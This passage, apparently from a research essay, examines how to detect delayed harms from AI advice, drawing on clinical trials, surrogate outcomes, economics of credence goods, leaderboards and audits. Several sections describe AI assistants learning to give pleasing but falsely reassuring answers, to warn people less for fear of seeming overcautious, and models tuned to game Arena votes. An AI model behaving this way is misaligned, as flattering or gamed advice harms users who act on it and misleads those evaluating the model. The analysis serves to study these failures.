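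For the same reason, the developer should compare everyone who was assigned to each version, whether or not they followed the advice. In the UK trial, people who acted on a chatbot's suggestions improved more than those who didn't, even when they had only talked with it about hobbies.

Randomising a small number of clinics or doctors can leave the groups unbalanced. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a tool based on GPT-4o that warned Kenyan clinicians about possible mistakes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomised 103 clinicians, not the 9,691 patients, and one clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, though this could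 be chance. An app can avoid most of this imbalance by randomising each user.

Developers can ethically randomise only between answers that seem acceptable on current evidence. Doctors know that sixty-year-old men with unexplained low iron need tests, so a developer could not falsely reassure half of them just to measure the harm. Outcome studies are most useful for questions that experts can't answer, such as how long people can safely wait before seeing a doctor about a common symptom.

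### Finding out what happened

Google enrolled about 40,000 people, of whom 13,917 completed a conversation and 1,228 reported a diagnosis. Many of those who reported no diagnosis may never have seen a doctor, so they didn't necessarily drop out.

However, these gaps could hide the harm a developer is looking for. A version that wrongly reassures people sends fewer of them to a doctor, so fewer have a diagnosis to report. If the developer compared versions by counting reported illnesses, the more dangerous one could look safer.

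The Kenyan researchers lost touch with far fewer people, only 90 of 9,702. They phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and called again every day if nobody answered. But they had enrolled only patients who agreed to these calls, and phoning thousands of people costs much more than sending a notification.

A developer could also ask users for feedback again when something relevant happens. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* describes BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate certain conversations with an assistant. If the user later receives a related email, such as a travel booking, BITE asks whether they would now change the rating. In a two-week trial, eight people rated 182 conversations and gave follow-up ratings for 71 of them. Most changes in trust were decreases, often after people had checked other sources. The trial was too small to show how common such changes are. An email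 trigger would also miss the man with low iron, because a missed referral produces no appointment email.

People's memories can also be unreliable. Breda and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have reported outdated or mistaken diagnoses. Users may also forget what the assistant said, so the developer should keep the conversation rather than ask them to recall it. Medical and tax records would avoid some of these errors and could show what happened to people who had stopped using the app, although medical records contain only the illnesses doctors have found.

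Linking such records to conversations creates a serious privacy risk. BITE keeps browsing data on the user's computer and asks permission to share only the data from between the conversation and the later event. Breda and colleagues released conversations without names to qualified researchers, but withheld raw data collected by users' wearable devices because they could not fully anonymise some of it.

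A health service could reduce the risk by keeping the medical records itself and giving the developer only totals for each group. The developer could use these totals to decide which version to release, but would need more detail to train on individual answers. The developer should also ask for consent before assigning people to versions. Those who agree may still differ from other users, but the assistant can't influence who agrees.

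### How many people would it take?

Suppose 1% of people who use the current version suffer a certain harm within a year, and the developer wants to know whether a new version raises this to 1.2%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates of harm. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the versions are equally safe. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The answer is about 43,000 people per group.

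| Harm with the current version | People per group to detect a rise of one fifth | People per group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,200 | 430 |
| 1% | 43,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 431,000 | 23,500 |

These numbers count only people who complete the follow-up. Among Google's participants who had a conversation, 9% reported a diagnosis. If the same share completed the follow-up, the developer would need to enroll about 480,000 people per group to detect a rise from 1% to 1.2%. A popular assistant has enough users for this, but a larger study doesn't correct the bias that arises when one version makes people less likely to discover or report a harm. Testing many harms at once also produces false alarms. A developer that checked 20 harms at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the versions were equally safe.

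The researchers in the Kenyan trial aimed to enroll 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. Reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths to the AI. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

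### Finding overtreatment by comparing groups

Someone who gets a clear result from a needless scan can't report that it was needless, but comparing groups of users can show that some scans were. Suppose 80 in every 1,000 users of one version of an AI have a scan, compared with 40 in every 1,000 users of another, and the two groups are equally healthy a year later. The extra 40 scans per 1,000 users apparently did no good, though nobody can tell which scans those were.

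The groups would have to be large enough to rule out a small benefit. The extra scans might be worthwhile if they caught one more dangerous illness per 1,000 users, and the table suggests that detecting a difference this small could take more than 20,000 people per group.

In the Kenyan trial, spending on antibiotics averaged $3.71 per patient in the AI group and $3.85 in the other, a significant difference after adjustment. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied, so their ratings did not reflect this difference. The lower spending is only weak evidence that the AI reduced overtreatment, because the analysis was not planned in advance and, as Agweyu and colleagues note, clinicians may simply have chosen cheaper antibiotics.

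### Using early signs to predict late harm

Some harms take too long to appear, so researchers use surrogate outcomes, early measures that predict later ones. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining several early measures into a surrogate index. A developer would use older data to learn how these measures predict the final outcome, then use that relationship to predict the outcome for people in a new experiment.

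Suppose older records show that 1% of people who had a follow-up test within six weeks later received a late diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had no test. A new version of the assistant raises the share who get tested from 40% to 60%. The predicted rate of late diagnoses then falls from

$$0.4\times1\%+0.6\times5\%=3.4\%\quad\text{to}\quad0.6\times1\%+0.4\times5\%=2.6\%$$

The developer would have an answer in six weeks instead of a year.

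*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this method. The experiment must assign people to versions fairly, which randomisation ensures. The early measures must capture the version's whole effect on the late outcome. They must also predict that outcome in the same way in the older data and the new experiment.

The prediction would fail if the new version sent people for a cheap test that misses most tumours, or if the people who got tested in the past were already healthier or more careful than those who did not. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden differences can make a change look more beneficial than it is. A change can even improve the early measure while worsening the late outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

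In a well-known example from medicine, people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that drugs to suppress those beats would save lives. A trial that began in 1987 tested this. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs suppressed the beats but more patients died. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial after an average of ten months because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs.

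A developer that used blood counts to judge advice about low iron could make a similar mistake. Iron tablets may improve the count for a while even if a tumour is still bleeding.

Surrogates have worked better for predicting how people use online services. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The two led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time, but the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the later results would have supported. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index closely matched those based on 18 months of actual revenue, while choosing whom to target by early revenue alone had no detectable benefit.

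The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that long-term effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-term ones, but the exceptions often involve content quality. Facebook switched off some of its rules against clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Bad advice that pleases people could follow a similar pattern. These companies were also measuring activity and revenue, which are much easier to predict from early behaviour than a missed illness.

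Optimising for a surrogate can stop it from predicting the long-term outcome. One of the experts gave the example of a company that finds that people active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If it then sends everyone a notification on day 7, activity that day will rise but will no longer predict later activity as it did. An assistant that learned to get users to book any test at all would undermine the six-week prediction in the same way. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that companies need at least a few to check their surrogates.

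### Why training should average losses, not count votes

Once the outcomes are known, a developer might ask people to compare the answers again and train on their new preferences. This can still favour harmful advice, for the same reason that showing each rater one simulated future can. The 95% of men with low iron who were never ill have no reason to change their minds, so people still prefer reassurance in about 61% of the comparisons, however many the developer collects.

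*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a general version of this. When people's preferences depend on information the reward model lacks, such as who has a tumour, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The Borda count ignores how much is at stake. *AllotNet* (2026) notes that the method can rank an option first even if it harms a minority.

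Training on preference data can also miss a good compromise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which one option is never the best on any question but has the highest total value. It loses to an option that wins on two questions and fails on the third. Similarly, advice to take iron tablets and have a test within two weeks might be no one's favourite but still be the best policy overall.

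The solution is to measure and average the losses. With the values used earlier, reassurance averages −0.2, because the few late diagnoses outweigh the many small gains, while a referral averages 0.5. About 300 men in each group would usually be enough to detect this difference, by the same kind of calculation as for the rates of harm.

Averaging star ratings would work less well, because the scale limits how much a bad outcome can lower the average. If the healthy men give reassurance five stars, the ill men give it one, and everyone gives the referral four, reassurance averages 4.8 and wins. The developer needs a scale on which a late diagnosis can count for far more than a wasted afternoon. Someone has to choose that scale, and patients, doctors and the company may disagree.

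A difference in outcomes between two versions is enough to make a decision about release, but it doesn't show which answers caused the harm. To use outcomes in training, the developer could randomise one feature of the advice, such as how readily the assistant recommends a doctor, and then train a reward model to predict the measured outcome instead of which answer people prefer. With enough cases, the model would learn the average harm from each kind of answer, with rare disasters counted in that average.

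### When the model changes before the results arrive

The Kenyan trial enrolled patients between April and July 2025 and used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025. By the time *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2026, newer models had replaced that version. The researchers call their findings a "temporal benchmark" for this reason.

Some results remain useful after the model is retired. If a study shows how long people can safely wait before seeking care for a symptom, the developer can teach this to later assistants. A finding that one version caused more harm than another is less useful once both versions are retired.

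A developer could keep a small random group of users on an older version to see whether its updates were making people better or worse off over the years. This would deny those users any improvements, and the comparison would measure the combined effect of many updates. Sigerson and colleagues describe how hard it is to work out which change in such a series caused the effect.

### What drug regulators do

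Drug regulators have long dealt with harms that appear only after a drug goes on sale. More than 80 million people took rofecoxib, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004. In one trial, the drug caused 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients with no history of heart disease, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

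Regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. The same paper cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported, and says that such reports are poor at revealing delayed harms or harms that are already common. For example, heart attacks have many causes, so a doctor may not suspect that a painkiller caused one.

*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found that health records from several databases could have revealed the problem in 2000 or 2001, about four years before the reports did. The researchers knew which harm to look for, so a regulator at the time might have taken longer.

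*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* recommends using reports for rare reactions that clearly point to a drug, and health records for common illnesses such as heart disease and cancer. The same division would make sense for AI advice. A user who is poisoned after following a chatbot's instructions will probably suspect the chatbot, but someone whose cancer is diagnosed late may never connect the delay with a reassuring conversation nine months earlier.

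*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting the UK medicines regulator's Yellow Card reporting scheme to cover mental health harms from AI. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points out that governments don't require anyone to report chatbot incidents, and that most people have never heard of the databases that collect them. Pulse Today reports that the UK regulator searched its Yellow Card database for incidents involving AI scribes, which write up medical consultations, and found none. Many drug reactions go unreported, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the scribes are safe.

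Health records would also be less useful for studying AI advice than they were for studying rofecoxib. They show who received a prescription, but rarely whether a patient consulted a chatbot, which version it was or what it said. Normally only the developer has that information, so a regulator could not carry out a similar study without the developer's cooperation.

### Who already tracks outcomes?

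OpenAI has worked with Penda Health, the company that runs the Kenyan clinics. Before the randomised trial, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group. In routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be chance. Relying only on the reviewers would have made the tool's benefit look clearer than the patients' answers supported.

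The Penda project and Google's symptom study both used patient outcomes for evaluation, but neither trained a model on them. Penda gave an existing model written instructions, and Google's five versions differed only in their instructions. Penda's tool advised clinicians, who could ignore it, so the results are weak evidence about people who act on a chatbot's advice alone.

Other projects follow what patients do next. Xi (2026), in *2 Minute Medicine*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of the care patients intended to seek after using an AI symptom checker and the care they actually sought. Cotte and colleagues concluded that the tool reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that Google and the US healthcare provider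 Included Health were planning a randomised study of conversational AI with real patients.

Regulators can require some follow-up as a condition of a trial. Since January 2026, Utah has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions, and Doctronic sends the state monthly reports. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, these reports focused on safety at first, with economic and public health outcomes to follow. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the main finding after five months was that doctors usually agreed with the AI's recommendations. Their agreement reflects expert opinion at the time of the decision, and patients could still have problems later with a renewal that both the doctor and the AI considered safe.

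## Can reputation discipline an adviser whose mistakes surface late?

Developers seldom track what happens to people who follow an assistant's advice, but users may discover a bad result themselves. In many markets, that is enough to keep sellers honest. Diners who get a bad meal stop going to the restaurant and warn their friends. An adviser can escape this punishment if the harm surfaces late or if nobody connects it with the advice.

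### What reputation needs

Reputation disciplines sellers of experience goods such as wine because customers learn how good the product was, know who sold it, and remember or tell others before the next sale. Suppose a garage saves €50 by changing the gasket in a car that needs a new cooler, and a ruined reputation would cost it €1,000 in later business. The garage gains by cheating if the chance of losing its reputation is below 5%.

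If the cooler leaks within days, perhaps 90% of drivers notice, 80% of those blame the garage, and half of those warn others, so the chance of ruin is 36%. If the damage appears a year later, perhaps 50% notice, 20% of those blame the garage, and 20% of those tell anyone. The chance of ruin falls to 2%, and the garage's expected loss is only €20.

*Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm invests in quality and customers learn about it from occasional public news. If bad products generate more bad news than good products do, a firm with a high reputation may keep investing to protect it. If the news does not depend on quality, the firm never invests.

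The table applies these conditions to the kinds of harm discussed earlier.

| Result of the advice | Does the user learn of it? | Does the user trace it to the assistant? | Do others hear in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program crashes on its first run | At once | Yes | Yes |
| A tax penalty for cashing in a pension | The following spring | Often | Only after many people have had the same advice |
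| A tumour found nine months late | Yes | Seldom, because illness has many causes | Seldom |
| Slightly lower wealth than other users | No | No | No |
| A needless scan with a clear result | No | No | They may hear that the advice was good |

In the last case, word of mouth can even improve the reputation of an assistant that overtreats people.

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) point out that eBay sellers can manage for a while without repeat business, and could build a good reputation to exploit later. A company that makes an AI assistant depends more on repeat business, but someone may return because the assistant writes good emails, without ever discovering that its pension advice was poor. The company may also have replaced the model by the time a user complains.

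### Experiments with repeat custom

In the 2011 laboratory market, Dulleck and colleagues let some clients recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Clients saw only their own history with each seller. In the market with neither liability nor verifiability, recognising sellers raised the share of clients who traded from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%. But undertreatment did not fall; it was 56%, compared with 53% among anonymous sellers. Clients still earned less than if they had stayed out of the market.

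When clients could identify sellers and choose among them, the market achieved 14% of the possible gains, about the same as when clients chose among anonymous sellers. In theory, almost full efficiency was possible because clients could reward an honest seller by going back. These clients learned after every round whether the treatment had worked, so reputation did little even without a delay. But experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues discuss, found that reputation improved markets for experience goods.

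Telling clients about other people's experiences may not solve the problem. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, Mimra and colleagues found that public information about sellers' past behaviour did not necessarily reduce fraud. Sellers cheated more when they competed on price, partly because low prices made a good reputation less valuable.

*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports laboratory experiments in which advisers showed little bias towards their own interests when they built reputations and clients used those reputations to choose among them. But when advisers had to disclose their conflicts of interest, biased advice returned in a form that clients found hard to detect.

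Henry Schneider used undercover visits to test whether the prospect of repeat business changed how garages treated customers. The driver claimed either to be new in town and looking for a reliable garage or to be leaving town. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that this prospect had no detectable effect on undertreatment (omitting needed repairs) or overtreatment (recommending unnecessary ones), although it lowered the average diagnosis fee by about 37%. Schneider's explanation is that customers can easily see the fee, so mechanics compete for their loyalty on that instead of on repair quality.

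*Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) describes 40 of these visits. Mechanics at 27 garages reported the loose battery cable, which could stop the car from starting, but only 11 mentioned the low coolant. The driver had complained about the starting problem, which probably explains much of the difference. But a driver would also soon notice if the car still failed to start, while low coolant might ruin the engine much later.

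In Germany, by contrast, Rasch and Waibel found that garages with less concern for their reputation overcharged more often. But only six of the 124 garages in the study overcharged at all, so this is weak evidence.

Clients also punish some mistakes more than others. In *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, Erlei and Meub (2024) had 300 people play a market game in groups of three experts and three clients. Clients could recognise each expert and saw which treatment they got and whether it worked. In the first ten rounds, undertreatment made a client about 38 percentage points more likely to switch to another expert in the next round. Overtreatment made switching only about 5 points more likely, which could be chance. Experts overtreated 55% of the clients with small problems, partly through honest misdiagnosis, and undertreated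 29% of those with big ones.

### When the right advice looks like cheating

Reputation can also make an honest expert behave worse. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which an expert's wish to look good destroys all the value of the market.

Wolitzky gives the example of a mechanic who serves one driver after another. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what is best for the driver, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later drivers can see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not which repairs the cars needed.

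If a mechanic replaces many engines in a row, drivers conclude that he is probably bad and stop coming. Suppose a good mechanic is one replacement away from losing his customers this way, and the next car needs a new engine. He will lose all his future business if he replaces it, but he can prove that he isn't the bad type by doing a useless tune-up instead.

Let the right repair be worth $u$ to the driver and the wrong one cost $w$. The good mechanic shares these gains and losses. He gives the future a weight $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the present the remaining $1-\delta$. His two choices are worth

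$$\text{new engine: }(1-\delta)u\qquad\text{tune-up: }-(1-\delta)w+\delta u$$

The tune-up is better for him if

$$\delta>\frac{u+w}{2u+w}$$

This holds for any $\delta$ above 0.75 when $u=1$ and $w=2$. At $\delta=0.9$, the correct repair is worth 0.1 to him and the wrong one is worth 0.7. He becomes more willing to harm the current driver as he cares more about future ones.

Drivers can predict that a mechanic in this position will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. This is wrong half the time and gives them an average payoff of $0.5\times1-0.5\times2=-0.5$, so they stop hiring the mechanic one engine replacement sooner. The previous replacement then becomes the one that drives customers away, and the same reasoning applies to it, and so on back to the first customer. If drivers always hire a mechanic they know to be good, a mechanic who cares enough about the future never gets any work,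 even if bad mechanics are rare.

For an AI assistant, the counterpart of the new engine is a warranted warning that seems like needless caution. In the earlier example of men with low iron, a referral was the better advice, but 19 out of 20 men who followed it would learn that they had no serious illness. Many might decide that the assistant is too cautious. An assistant that sends everyone to a doctor would have given them the same advice, so they can't easily tell good judgement from excessive caution. A developer afraid of a reputation for nagging might train its assistant to warn people less, even when they need the warning.

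The effect may not be this extreme. Unlike the mechanic in the model, who can't explain anything, an assistant can explain that five men in a hundred have a dangerous illness. Ely and Välimäki also show that the market need not collapse if clients take a long view as well, and many people use the same assistant for years. Wolitzky adds that the problem disappears if there are enough mechanics, relative to bad ones, who always do the right repair whatever it does to their reputation. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, Grosskopf and Sarin found hardly any evidence of bad reputation in the laboratory. They also found that the benefits of reputation were generally smaller than theory predicted.

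There is better evidence that customers reward firms for giving them the result they want. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to a vehicle emissions testing firm where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. Firms' failure rates also affected demand among customers in general. Drivers may have knowingly preferred a pass, since a failed test costs them money while the pollution mostly harms other people. Someone with a hidden tumour has much more reason to want an honest test, but may still prefer the adviser who brings good news.

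### Skilled experts who refuse help

Concern for reputation can also stop experts from using tools that would improve their advice. In Erlei and Meub's market, one expert in each group diagnosed problems correctly 75% of the time and the other two only 50% of the time. Clients didn't know which expert was more accurate. After ten rounds, experts could rent an algorithm that raised their accuracy to as much as 90%. Renting it added 10 coins to the client's bill, and clients could see who had rented it.

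Over the next 15 rounds, the less skilled experts rented the algorithm 73% of the time and the skilled ones 45%. In another version, experts could pay the same amount to improve their own skill, and the two groups did so equally often. The researchers concluded that some skilled experts avoided the algorithm to show that they didn't need it. In a second experiment, the difference disappeared when only one round remained and experts had no future reputation to protect.

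Refusing the algorithm was not always a mistake for the client, because the algorithm cost money and helped skilled experts less. But a doctor might also avoid a useful diagnostic tool for fear of looking less competent. An AI assistant could learn a similar habit if users take a confident answer as a sign of competence and a search, a question or a referral as a sign of ignorance.

### Do clients' ratings track quality?

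Ratings can reflect things that clients can't judge. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, sent undercover customers to 58 computer repair shops in Berlin. Each customer brought a laptop whose memory modules the researchers had loosened, so the right repair was to push them back in. All the shops fixed the laptop. Those with above-median online ratings charged an average of €43.48, while those below the median charged €59.52.

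Few of the reviewers could have known whether they had paid for unnecessary work. Their star ratings depended mostly on whether the staff were friendly and the repair succeeded. Shops that did well on these visible qualities apparently also tended to be more honest about which work was needed.

This link may not hold once sellers try to improve their ratings directly. The review site Yelp filters out reviews it considers unreliable, and Kerschbamer and colleagues examined these separately. Positive reviews that passed the filter were associated with lower repair prices, but positive reviews that failed it were associated with higher ones. The rejected reviews averaged 4.28 stars, compared with 3.94 for those that passed. Training an assistant on ratings can weaken the link in a similar way, even without fake reviews, because it rewards friendliness whether or not the advice is good.

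In medicine, patients' ratings can be compared with deaths. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) did this using a national survey of about 52,000 American adults. The most satisfied quarter of patients spent about 9% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and were more likely to enter hospital. Their risk of death over the following years was also 26% higher, after adjustment for differences in health and other factors.

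One explanation is that doctors please patients by giving them treatments they don't need. Another is that very ill patients get more of their doctors' time and are grateful for it. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (2015) used the same survey to study causes of death. Higher satisfaction was associated with more deaths that medical care could not have prevented, but not with significantly more deaths that it could have prevented. If treatments given to please patients were killing them, we would expect a clearer link with preventable deaths. More than half of the patients also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so a single rating is a poor measure of years of care.

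Other studies found the opposite of Fenton's result. Tsai, Orav and Jha (2015), in *Patient Satisfaction and Quality of Surgical Care in US Hospitals*, compared nearly 3,000 hospitals. After adjustment, 3.1% of surgical patients died in the hospitals with the highest satisfaction and 3.6% in those with the lowest. Well-run hospitals may be better at both surgery and communication. Surgical patients can also see much of what matters, such as whether a nurse comes when they call, and many complications appear within days. The result is therefore encouraging for care whose results appear quickly, but it doesn't show that patients can detect a missed referral.

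### When bad news arrives late

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) studies how delayed bad news about products affects customers of an online platform. The platform offers a user one of several products, each either good or bad. Good products never produce bad news. Ordinary bad products produce it at a rate $\gamma$, but "glossy" bad products have some feature that hides it for a while. The gloss wears off at a rate $\rho$, and only then can the bad news arrive.

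If a person keeps using a glossy bad product, the probability that they have seen no bad news by time $t$ is

$$\frac{\gamma e^{-\rho t}-\rho e^{-\gamma t}}{\gamma-\rho}$$

Suppose bad news about a product takes a month on average to arrive once nothing hides it. After three months, only 5% of ordinary bad products still have a clean record. For bad products with a gloss that hides their flaws at first, the figure is about 6% if the gloss lasts a week on average and about 80% if it lasts nine months.

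A clean record then makes users too confident. Suppose half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy, meaning that their flaws don't show for nine months. A user who has seen no bad news after three months should be about 70% sure that the product is good. But AI lets the platform learn from similar customers which products are glossy. If it offers a glossy product, the user is still about 70% sure that the product is good, even though it is certainly bad. The model assumes that users don't realise what the platform knows.

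Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the platform's extra knowledge helps users when gloss wears off quickly, because the platform mostly guides them to better products. When gloss lasts long enough, the same knowledge makes users worse off and the platform richer. A larger choice of products then harms users further, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from. The version published in 2025, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, reports the same three results.

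An assistant can write an almost unlimited number of answers, and a reward model trained on immediate ratings learns which of them look good at first. This could have the same effect even if nobody at the company knows which answers those are. The reputation model may still overstate how well reputation works for advice, because it assumes that someone who keeps using a bad product eventually learns that it is bad. Someone who follows an assistant's advice once may never learn that it was wrong.

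### Asking someone else

People can check advice before any harm occurs by getting a second opinion. Since 2016, German patients have had a right to a free one before certain operations that surgeons are prone to overuse. Some Swiss insurers give discounts of 10% to 15% to customers who promise to get one before certain surgeries.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky in which a client consults experts until two of them recommend the same treatment. Diagnosis takes effort that the client can't see, and there are so many possible treatments that an expert who doesn't make that effort would almost never guess the right one. Two experts will therefore recommend the same treatment only if both have made the effort.

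In the laboratory, Mimra and colleagues found that the chance to get a second opinion reduced overtreatment, but it made the market significantly more efficient only when the second opinion was cheap. Results from real markets are weaker. When a patient told Swiss dentists that he had also posted his X-ray on a website to get advice from other dentists, the rate of unnecessary recommendations fell only from 29% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. The possibility of a second opinion may also make experts behave worse. In some models, they deliberately give the wrong treatment because a client who learned the true diagnosis could take it to a cheaper rival.

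Getting a second opinion from another AI model costs almost nothing, but the two models may share the same errors. Suppose two assistants each wrongly answer 10% of yes-or-no questions about whether to see a doctor. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time and both are right 81% of the time, so an answer they agree on is wrong in about 1.2% of cases. If the second assistant is wrong in half of the cases where the first one is, both are wrong 5% of the time and both are right 85% of the time. An agreed answer is then wrong in about 5.6% of cases, though the agreement probably makes the user feel much surer of it.

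Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. The test questions had known answers, so the figure may not apply to personal advice. But developers who train on similar texts and ratings could easily produce several assistants that are each too reassuring.

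Whether second opinions help also depends on how people use them. Suppose a user needs a warning, and each of three assistants independently gives it 80% of the time. If the user asks all three and follows the majority, they get the warning about 90% of the time. But a user who dislikes warnings and stops asking once an assistant reassures them will be wrongly reassured about 49% of the time, compared with 20% if they ask only one assistant.

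Showing an AI's opinion to a human expert can help if the expert then examines the problem properly, but it can backfire. Before the Berlin study, Kerschbamer and colleagues took laptops with the same fault to shops in other German cities. Customers who offered no diagnosis paid an average of €38. Those who mentioned a vague but correct guess from the internet paid about the same, and those who mentioned a wrong one paid about €29 more. Customers can't tell a right guess from a wrong one, so it was better on average to say nothing. Patients need to describe their symptoms to a doctor, but they could do so before mentioning a chatbot's diagnosis.

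### Leaderboards built on votes

Public leaderboards give AI models a reputation that doesn't depend on one person's experience. On Arena, the best known, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes using a method based on the Bradley-Terry formula.

Like other feedback given during the interaction, these votes on advice miss harms that surface later, and collecting more votes doesn't fix this. The votes are more informative when visitors can check the answer on the spot, for example by running a program.

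Arena can adjust its scores for the length and formatting of answers, which sway voters, because a computer can count words and headings. To adjust for false reassurance in the same way, its operators would first have to find out which reassurances were false.

Companies also value a high rank enough to pursue it directly. In April 2025, Meta advertised the high Arena score of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before the Llama 4 release. When a company picks the best-scoring of many versions, it selects for whatever voters like, just as an assistant does when it picks the best-scoring of 16 answers.

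The Berlin repair shops are a reason to give such rankings some weight, since models that voters like may also tend to give sounder advice. Arena could test this by asking some voters who actually needed the advice to vote again months later. Even then, it would learn only about the harms those voters had noticed.

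## Can certification, audits or liability replace the user's own judgement?

Votes on a leaderboard come from people who can't see most delayed harms. An expert body could test assistants on users' behalf, or the law could make developers pay when advice goes wrong. Either would spare users from judging advice they don't understand. But an auditor may have reasons to hide bad results, and someone harmed by advice may be unable to prove what caused the loss. American states have begun to regulate powerful AI models, but their new laws cover catastrophes, not ordinary bad advice.

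### What a certifier can test

A certifier is an outside body that examines a product and vouches for it. It can hire doctors and tax lawyers who can recognize a good answer. It can compare thousands of answers, while a user sees only a few, and it can wait a year to find out how the advice turned out.

A certifier can audit the developer's process, for example by checking whether doctors really review the assistant's health answers. It can also give the assistant test cases whose right answers it already knows, so a friendly tone can't affect the result. Researchers tested repair shops in a similar way, by bringing in laptops with a known fault. Finally, the certifier can study outcome data for the population. The table shows which harms each method can detect.

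| What the certifier examines | Delayed harms it can find | Delayed harms it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's process | Harms that the developer's own rules should prevent, such as dangerous drug combinations | Harms that nobody at the company thought of |
| Answers to set cases | Missed referrals, needless scans, forgotten tax penalties, different advice for men and women | Harms that experts don't know about, and bad advice on questions with no agreed answer |
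| Outcomes in use | Unexpected harms, and overtreatment that shows only when someone compares groups | Very rare harms, and harms that nobody records |

The number of cases needed depends on how rare the failure is. An assistant that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 randomly chosen cases with probability

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.05$$

A perfect score on 300 cases is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 cases. An assistant can answer that many quickly, but experts have to write the cases and agree on the answers. The cases must also resemble what users ask.

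### Who pays the auditor

An audit is itself a credence good, because the people who rely on it can't tell how carefully the auditor looked. If the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor can win more business with a reputation for leniency than with one for accuracy.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether outside auditors reported truthfully in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, which measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid these firms. On paper, a dishonest auditor could lose its certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers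 estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

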